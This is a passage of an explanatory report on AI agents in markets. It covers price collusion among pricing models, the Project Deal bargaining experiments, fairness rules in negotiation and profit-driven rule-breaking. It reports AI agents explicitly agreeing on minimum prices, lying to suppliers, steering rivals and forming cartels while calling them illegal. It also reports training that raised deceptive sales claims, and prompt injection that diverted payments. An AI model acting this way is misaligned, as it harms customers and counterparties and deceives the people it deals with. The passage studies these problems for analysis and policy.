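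Sellers in this market have a strong incentive to undercut each other. If all four charge the monopoly price of $2.05, each sells to 19% of potential customers and earns $0.20 per potential customer. If one seller cuts its price to $1.50 while the others keep theirs at $2.05, it gives up more than half its markup, but its share of customers rises to 68% and its profit to $0.34. The other three sellers' profits fall to $0.08 each, about what they would earn at the Nash price.

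The table gives the average collusion index (0 for Nash profits, 1 for monopoly profits) over the last 50 periods. For mixed markets, the third column gives the average index the same models reached in single-model markets. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

| Sellers' models | Collusion index | Average of single-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
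|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | $1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | $2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | $1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | $2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | $1.55 | 3 |
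| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | $1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | $1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly profit because in 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away. In four of the Gemini runs, all four sellers also priced too high, opening at $3.00 and staying there. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned at the Nash price, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. On average, customers in the Gemini-only and GPT-only markets were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly.

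One sentence in the instructions changed GPT-4's prices considerably, so it is safer to call the tendency to collude a property of the model under these instructions than simply "a property of the model", as Lee does.

### Why mixing has no single effect

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, a gap that could easily be chance. Among the mixed markets, the index was above 0.40 when Gemini was combined with Claude or DeepSeek, and below 0.40 when Claude was combined with DeepSeek or GPT.

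Lee's explanation starts with the opening prices. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods as the agents reacted to one another. After that, Gemini and Claude almost stopped reacting, and prices stayed roughly where they were. Gemini, for example, changed its price in half of all periods before period 30 but in only 8% afterwards. Because Gemini started higher than Claude, it also settled at a higher price, and so did its partners. DeepSeek pulled Claude's price down further by answering 63% of new undercuts in the early periods with a cut of its own.

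When three sellers each used a different model, Gemini's opening price fell, and half the runs ended near the Nash price. This is the best evidence that mixing models can help customers. The drop was almost the same in both batches of ten runs. The results for pairs of models are less reliable. None is statistically significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, and adding GPT to Gemini lowered the index in the first batch but raised it in the second.

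Whether prices settle depends mostly on whether any seller uses GPT. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Two GPT sellers were enough to unsettle prices even among Gemini sellers, whose prices settled in 19 of 20 runs when every seller used Gemini. The GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals'. The other agents treated these changes as information about the market and responded, which gave the GPT agents new price changes to follow.

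### The seller that raises the price earns less

In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers kept the price high for everyone. They charged $1.85 on average, and the DeepSeek sellers charged $1.79. At those prices, each DeepSeek seller gets about 250 of 1,000 potential customers and earns $197, while each Gemini seller gets about 196 and earns $167.

An attentive rival would respond to being undercut, but after period 30, Gemini sellers cut their prices after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers after 18%. A slightly cheaper seller could therefore keep its advantage for the rest of the run. These low rates also suggest that the threat of retaliation did little to keep prices high. The agents could probably have earned more by undercutting further, but Lee didn't force any large price cuts to see how the others would respond.

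In the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models shared a market, although in those figures Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Economists have long described a similar pattern among human firms, in which the firm that leads prices up loses business to firms that follow with slightly lower prices. For a regulator, this means the firm that raised the price may not be the one that gained most.

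Fish and colleagues found a smaller version of this when they gave two GPT-4 agents different sets of instructions. Both still charged more than the Nash price, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than the other and earned more.

### Which model would an owner choose?

If raising prices benefits rivals more than the shops that do it, owners might avoid models that raise prices. To see whether they would, we can turn Lee's results into an agent design game in which two owners each run two of the four shops and choose one model for both shops. The table shows the collusion index of an owner's shops, which measures how well that owner does.

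| Owner's model | Rival: Gemini | Rival: Claude | Rival: DeepSeek | Rival: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| **Claude** | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| **GPT** | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

An owner earns the most by choosing Claude if its rival uses Gemini, and Gemini if its rival uses Claude. So in equilibrium, one owner picks each model, which produces the most collusive market Lee found and leaves customers about as badly off as a monopoly would. The Gemini owner earns a little less than its rival but would earn even less by switching models.

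The difference between 0.95 and 0.87 is small enough to be noise. If DeepSeek is really the better reply to Gemini, the equilibrium becomes Gemini and DeepSeek, where the index is still 0.73. Lee didn't test markets with three sellers on one model and one on another, so we can't tell from the results what a single seller would gain by switching. But they do suggest that a market won't necessarily be competitive when owners choose different models, since owners may choose that combination because it is profitable.

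### When the agents can talk

Sellers in these experiments had to infer everything from prices. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

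Even without a direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers of identical goods would also match prices under perfect competition. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence of collusion. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites an Andon Labs report that Claude Opus 4.6 made similar offers in business simulations, proposing common prices to rival agents.

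### Dividing products and holding down bids

Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues had two firms choose how much to sell of two products, where each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. According to Lee's summary, the agents (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) divided the market without communicating, as each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply.

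Competing firms would also specialise to some extent, so we need to compare withdrawal with competition to see what it adds. Suppose two firms sell the same two products. Each can make one of them for nothing and the other for 6 a unit, with the cheaper product differing between firms. The price of each product is 30 minus the total quantity of it sold. In the Nash equilibrium, the firm with the lower cost sells 12 units of a product, the other sells 6, and the price is 12. Each firm earns 144 + 36 = 180 across both products. If each firm withdraws from the product that costs it more to make, the remaining seller of each product produces 15 units and charges 15, and each firm earns 225. Customers then pay 25% more per unit, even though the firms haven't fixed a price.

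Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) later used a similar market to compare pairs of agents from the same provider with pairs from different providers. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded roughly as much as the same-provider pairs. This fits Lee's overall average, but two-seller markets can't show what happens when one unstable agent joins several others.

In auctions, bidders gain from collusion and the auctioneer loses. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied collusion between language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Fish and colleagues tested a simpler case, a first-price auction between two GPT-4 bidders who valued the item equally. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. When the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, the bidders often bid well below the value, and each earned 11.5%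 of it on average. They earned 0.6% when the instructions pointed out instead that higher bids win more often.

### Do the results hold for other models and markets?

Replications have been mixed. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two sets of instructions. With the first, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the Nash price. The wording of the instructions affected prices in both experiments, but both versions raised prices only in the original.

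In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using only the first instructions. The price averaged $1.79, between the Nash and monopoly prices. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but it is far more capable than GPT-4 or any of the models in Lee's experiment, so high prices are not limited to weak models. The result also suggests that Lee's findings about "GPT" shouldn't be applied to all OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano with almost no reasoning never settled on a price, but a larger model with more reasoning might behave quite differently in a mixed market.

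The information an owner gives its agent may matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price each period kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, ended up near the competitive price. Further tests suggested that most of this difference came from the information the agents saw. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when the agents had only summaries and couldn't see the rival's prices.

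High prices also attract stronger competitors, which can undercut them. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a conventional learning algorithm that could work out what every price would have earned kept its price just below the language model's. It took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped keeping its price high, and prices fell. An owner who noticed such losses would presumably replace the agent or change its instructions sooner, but most of these experiments didn't allow for that.

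The customers in these experiments are formulas that respond to prices but can't haggle, wait for a sale or send an agent to search for new sellers. Good shopping agents would make undercutting more profitable by sending more customers to the cheapest seller. That alone may not bring prices down to the competitive level, since Bichler and colleagues' full-history agents kept prices above it even when the cheapest seller got every customer. Shopping agents also have biases. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit these biases, and customers lost out without any agreement between the two.

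## Who gains when a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one?

Few people haggle over a kettle, because the saving isn't worth the trouble. Agents could haggle over almost anything with very little effort, and prices would then depend partly on which side had the better agent.

Suppose the owner of a bike would sell it for anything above $30 and a buyer would pay up to $70. The surplus from the trade is the difference between those limits, $40, and the price determines how the two people divide it.

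| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $65 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $32 | $40 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A better bargainer can take more of the $40 but can't make it larger, and one that holds out for too much can lose all of it. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), an experiment on bargaining between language models, scores its agents the same way, with no extra reward for reaching a deal or for being fair.

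The two prices in this example come from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), but the limits are invented. One agent sold a broken folding bike for $65. In a parallel run of the same market, a weaker agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

### Project Deal

In Project Deal, Anthropic had AI agents trade people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee got a $100 budget. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting their owners again.

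Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know this. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

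The table shows how much difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

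The price estimates compare sales of the same item across runs. They are averages, so the average price of $20.05 is a better comparison than the median, and it puts the advantage at 12% to 13%. Anthropic presents the estimates alongside the median price of $12, which makes the advantage look like about a fifth of the price.

For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby, and a buyer bargained the price down to $35.

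If everyone upgraded to Opus, the price advantages would nearly cancel out. An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. Choosing a model is therefore an agent design game in which each owner has a reason to upgrade, although upgrading mostly moves money between owners. The totals show no overall gain from the extra deals, although there might be one. The real all-Opus run produced 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of which included Haiku agents, averaged about 199.

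Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the deals that took place were not random. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference reflects better searching rather than better haggling, though the owner benefits either way.

### Would you notice that your agent was worse?

Most participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

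The survey could have missed a moderate preference, because with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant. It also isn't surprising that people overlook a couple of dollars on a second-hand item with no fixed price. But that is still a problem, because an owner who doesn't notice the loss has no reason to switch agents.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and every agent came from one provider. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Companies bargaining with strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, so the gap could be larger in a real market. It could also be smaller if today's cheap models already bargain well enough.

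### Does it help to tell an agent to be tough?

In Project Deal, some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked them to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude they wanted prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for this, the gain was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

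The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent stayed in character throughout, even while buying the $65 bike. But people chose their own instructions, so comparing instructions is less reliable than comparing models. Someone who asks for a tough negotiator may differ from the rest in other ways, such as what they have to sell.

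Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that 201 people took part. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also tried to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Ruthlessness improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved it by six times as much.

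Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The agents' limited knowledge of their owners held the market back most. An agent that misjudges what its owner wants can negotiate well and still get the wrong thing. When participants ranked ten books, their agents put pairs of books in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

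*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a much larger study by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. In an international competition, people wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then negotiated more than 180,000 times over matters such as rental and employment contracts. Warm agents (those that were friendly, showed gratitude and asked questions) did better on every main measure. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value, but dominance was associated with long conversations, which often ended without a deal.

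In the bike example, a warmer agent can earn more by closing more deals. An agent that wins 70% of the $40 surplus but closes only half its deals earns an average of $14 per attempt. A warmer agent that settles for 50% but closes 90% of its deals averages $18.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Competitors worked hard on their prompts, whereas Project Deal's participants mentioned a preference in a ten-minute interview. Also, 180,000 negotiations can reveal effects too small to detect among 69 people. Anthropic also cites work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance. For a typical owner, though, the choice of model probably matters more than adding "be tough" to the prompt.

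### Bad deals and first offers

Weak agents can also lose money without being outbargained. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer products. As in Project Deal, more capable models generally got better terms. Some agents also made mistakes that few people would make: buyers went over budget or paid more than the listed price, and sellers accepted less than the product had cost them. Others kept haggling with no prospect of a deal. Besides moving surplus from one owner to another, such errors can leave an owner worse off than if they hadn't used an agent, as when a buyer pays $80 for a bike worth $70 to them.

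Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested the steps before haggling in a simulated market where customers' agents searched for restaurants and home-improvement services, asked businesses for offers, and paid for one. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcomes for customers. But all the models tended to accept the first decent offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

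Longer lists of search results often led to worse outcomes, contrary to what people expect from software that can compare options without fatigue. Most agents contacted only a few of the available businesses, so the extra options gave them more ways to settle on a poor one.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, using methods that ranged from fake awards to prompt injection (hiding instructions to the agent in a message). None of the methods worked on Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection diverted every payment to the manipulator. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact results are out of date, but a market will still contain old and cheap agents alongside the best ones.

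### Whose side is the agent on?

A skilled AI agent may still not use its skill for its owner, as can happen with human estate agents. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared homes that estate agents sold for clients with homes the agents owned. The agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. The likely reason is that an agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 from an extra $10,000, and so has an incentive to persuade clients to accept early offers.

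Waiting another nine days is no burden to software, so this particular conflict may fade. But the provider's revenue can create others. Suppose an agent finds the same kettle at two shops. One charges $40 and pays the provider nothing, while the other charges $44 and pays the provider $3 per sale. If the agent picks the second shop, its owner loses $4 and its provider gains $3. Project Deal suggests that many owners wouldn't notice a loss of that size. They also couldn't easily tell whether the agent was favoring its provider or was just bad at shopping.

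An owner could check an agent's result by giving the same task to an agent from another provider, but only if the shop or platform admits outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to decide strategically whether to exclude rivals. They also predict strong demand for reliable information about how agents perform, although providers may design agents to do well on the published tests. According to Colliander, Project Swap's researchers suggest that agents may need certification, including a test of whether an agent has understood its client. They compare this with the licensing exams that human brokers must pass and with American stockbrokers' duty to seek the best available price.

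An agent's loyalty to its owner is harder to define when one provider's model represents both sides, as in Project Deal. If the provider makes the model bargain harder for buyers, sellers who use the same model are hurt. The provider could instead train the model to seek fair outcomes, but its users may then do worse against ruthless agents.

Colliander recounts an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The newspaper's sources said Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its owner, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. One idea was to have the owner sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

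The rules for lawyers offer a partial answer. In the United States, a lawyer may not lie about important facts in a negotiation but may usually bluff about the lowest settlement the client would accept. These rules limit the methods a lawyer can use, but not how much each side can get. A rule requiring fair shares would be much harder to apply, because the two sides may disagree about how much there is to share.

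### When the same fairness rule blocks a sale

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses that disagreement. A seller's owner promises to leave the buyer a share η of what the item is worth to the buyer. The buyer's owner tells its agent to insist on a share σ of that worth. Neither agent knows the true figure, so the seller's agent uses its own estimate, *m*^S, and the buyer's agent uses *m*^B. The seller's agent asks for (1 − η)*m*^S, and the buyer's agent accepts at most (1 − σ)*m*^B. A sale therefore requires

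(1 − η) *m*^S ≤ (1 − σ) *m*^B

Suppose both owners choose 20%. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth $200 to the buyer and asks for $160. The buyer's agent estimates $180 and will pay no more than $144. The sale fails, even if the item cost the seller only $100 and both owners would have been happy with $130. When the two owners choose the same percentage, the sale fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher. If each estimate is equally likely to be higher, the rule blocks half of all sales.

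A more generous seller would lose fewer sales. If the estimates typically differ by about 10% (the difference in their logarithms is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1), a seller who promises 28% to a buyer who insists on 20% completes about 85% of sales. Haggling would also save some of the lost sales. Xie rules out haggling by assuming that owners set firm limits in advance, as a cautious owner might when its agent could be outbargained.

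The buyer's agent doesn't doubt that the seller followed its rule, so proof of that wouldn't help in this case. Proof of the information behind the seller's estimate might help, since it could persuade the buyer's agent that the item is worth more. But such proof also helps the seller charge more, and it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Proof that the seller follows its rule does help when the buyer suspects otherwise. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer that can't check insists on 25% of the value, and the seller keeps the freedom to charge whatever earns most. Once the seller can prove that it follows a restrained rule, the buyer insists on only 5%, and the seller earns 29% more before paying for the proof. Xie chose these numbers to show that both sides can relax in this way, and other numbers give different results.

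Sellers have good reason to estimate what each buyer would pay. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023) in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Buyers' total surplus fell by 23%, although more than 60% of them paid less than before. A buyer's agent that reveals how much its owner wants something could cost the owner more than one that haggles badly. Sellers that overcharge also risk losing customers. Xie cites another experiment, by Anderson and Simester (2010), in which customers who learned that an item they had recently bought was now much cheaper placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months.

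### Trades that are now too much trouble

So far the surplus has been fixed, but agents could also create surplus by making new trades worthwhile. Suppose a sale would produce a surplus of $15, but the buyer and the seller would each have to spend $10 worth of time finding each other and agreeing on a price, so they don't trade. If agents cut that cost to $1 each, the sale goes ahead and leaves $13 to share. Even a buyer whose weak agent pays $2.45 too much is probably better off than without the sale.

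Shahidi and colleagues' main argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the costs of using markets explain much of how firms and economies are organised. Because agents can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep going after repeated failures, people would attempt things they now consider not worth the effort. The biggest gains might go to people who rarely bargain. Someone who buys a house once a decade faces professionals who negotiate sales every week, and an agent that had learned from millions of sales could make up for that difference in experience.

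Project Deal gives this argument some support. In one of its trades, a buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, a deal few people would take the time to arrange themselves. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

But cheap bargaining doesn't remove the incentive to bluff. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a test of honesty in bargaining agents, uses a simple rule: both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between. Suppose they have one try, and each side's true limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, which economists worked out in 1983, buyers offer less than their limit and sellers ask for more, so they trade only if the deal would create at least $25 of surplus. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail. These are the smallest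 ones, so they account for only 16% of the possible surplus, but cheap agents are supposed to make small trades possible. Better agents wouldn't fix this, because it happens even when both sides play perfectly.

More haggling could also hurt people who now benefit from fixed prices. A shop that charges everyone $40 for a kettle protects poor negotiators from paying more than other customers. If the shop's agent starts bargaining with every customer, those with weak agents lose that protection.

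*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of agents could make inequality worse. According to Colliander, Vaccaro thinks agents could either reduce inequality or increase it. Capable models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford a human negotiator, but the gap would grow if the strongest agents went mainly to those with the most money. People who make large deals gain more from a better agent. A 1% better price is worth $5,000 to someone selling a $500,000 house and 12 cents to someone selling a $12 book, while running the model may cost about the same for both.

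## How do agents come to deceive, exploit or break rules for profit?

An agent that tries to earn as much as possible may do so in ways its owner would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase. No employment contract covers everything, but workers fill the gaps using law, custom and a fair idea of what the boss would say.

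An owner who tells an agent to "maximise profit" leaves similar gaps. Few shop owners would think to tell a new manager not to invent quotes from suppliers. Language models are better placed than the robot because their training text includes a lot about law and custom, and they often recognise an unwritten rule. But they may not give that rule any weight when it conflicts with profit.

### When breaking a rule pays

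In the Harvard SEAS interview *The unintended consequences of rationality*, David Parkes gives the example of an AI car told to reach the city as quickly as possible. The car might run some red lights after weighing the time saved against the chance of getting caught. Suppose waiting at a red light takes one minute and a police stop takes 15. Running the light then saves time on average if the chance of a stop is below one in 15.

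More generally, a forbidden strategy pays on average whenever

*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. Suppose a shop's agent can earn an extra $2,000 a year by selling refurbished kettles as new, with a 2% chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected penalty is $1,000, so the fraud pays. A regulator could change that by raising the chance of detection above 4% or the fine above $100,000.

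A penalty deters an agent only if it counts against whatever the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time will ignore a fine, because the fine doesn't slow it down. Its objective may also leave out the risk to pedestrians.

### One agent in 300 is enough

Most people running a shop never work out whether fraud would pay, because they never seriously consider it. An agent that searches widely for profitable actions is more likely to come across fraud, and in a market with many agents, the chance that at least one does is higher still.

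Suppose 300 agents search independently, and each has a 1% chance of finding a harmful but profitable strategy. On average three will find it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The danger of a shared model is that when one copy finds a strategy, many others are probably close to finding it too. If all 300 agents were exact copies in identical circumstances, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them found the strategy, but if one did, all 300 would. With ten different models and 30 exact copies of each, the chance would be about 10%, and if any agent found the strategy, at least 30 would. Real copies generate text with some randomness and deal with different customers, so their searches are partly independent.

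Owners can then spread the strategy without knowing that it exists. An owner who copies a successful rival's model and instructions sees better sales, but may never read the messages that produced them. Suppose three agents have found the strategy and earn more than the rest. If a tenth of the remaining owners copy one of them each month, more than half the market will be using the strategy after seven months.

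### Moloch's Bargain

The same kind of selection can happen inside a single model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for real electronics from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality, commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other pitch. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. In the other tasks, the model wrote campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news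 articles.

The table shows results for the second version. The third column shows how often the trained model beat the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
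|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, falsehoods increased along with success, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the pitch included a "soft and flexible silicone material", which appears nowhere in the product description. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

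The increases sound larger in the paper's abstract because it gives them in relative terms. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deception from the other. The rise in deception is also not robust. El and Zou had GPT-4o grade the sales pitches three times, and in two of the gradings it flagged exactly as many of Llama's pitches before training as after.

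The evidence on sales is stronger in a repeat of the experiment, where El and Zou described the simulated customers by demographic facts such as age and income instead of by biography. The share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, and it rose in all three gradings. But disinformation in the election task didn't rise on average with this audience, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Training for success can make a model less honest, but how much seems to depend on the audience.

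The lies that the grader caught can't explain most of the commercial gain. The share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose by 0.3 percentage points in the first experiment. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points by which the model beat an even split. Something else, such as livelier writing, must account for the rest. An owner could presumably give up the lies and keep most of the sales, but an owner who looked only at sales would have no reason to separate the two.

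The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone and return it, which made the chance of detection zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know better and penalise invented claims. When people compared the pitches, they chose the trained Llama's over the untrained one's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but they had no product to check either. El and Zou argue that if software does the buying, training on simulated customers will closely resemble the real market. A buying agent that checked claims and returned misdescribed goods would make lying less profitable.

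### A year of running vending machines

Training isn't always needed to produce this behaviour. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, each AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees, and its score is an average over five runs. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

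In the single-player test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, Futurism reports. In an example from Claude World, it lied to a supplier, saying it was a loyal customer who bought "exclusively from you" when it was also buying from others, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. According to Futurism, it also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold stock at a markup to those that had run short.

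The next models didn't follow a steady trend. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models and still joined price cartels, but did so less than they had. Andon Labs could find none of the earlier models' deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.8.

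Claude Fable 5 reversed some of that improvement less than two weeks later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten, so the figures are suggestive but not conclusive. Part of the gap may also come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of its emails that were about coordinating was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

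Fable 5 colluded despite recognizing that price-fixing was wrong. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the conduct, which would fit the condition above. The emails make this hard to believe, since a written proposal to fix prices is strong evidence of collusion. A simpler possibility is that Fable 5's training discouraged fraud more strongly than collusion.

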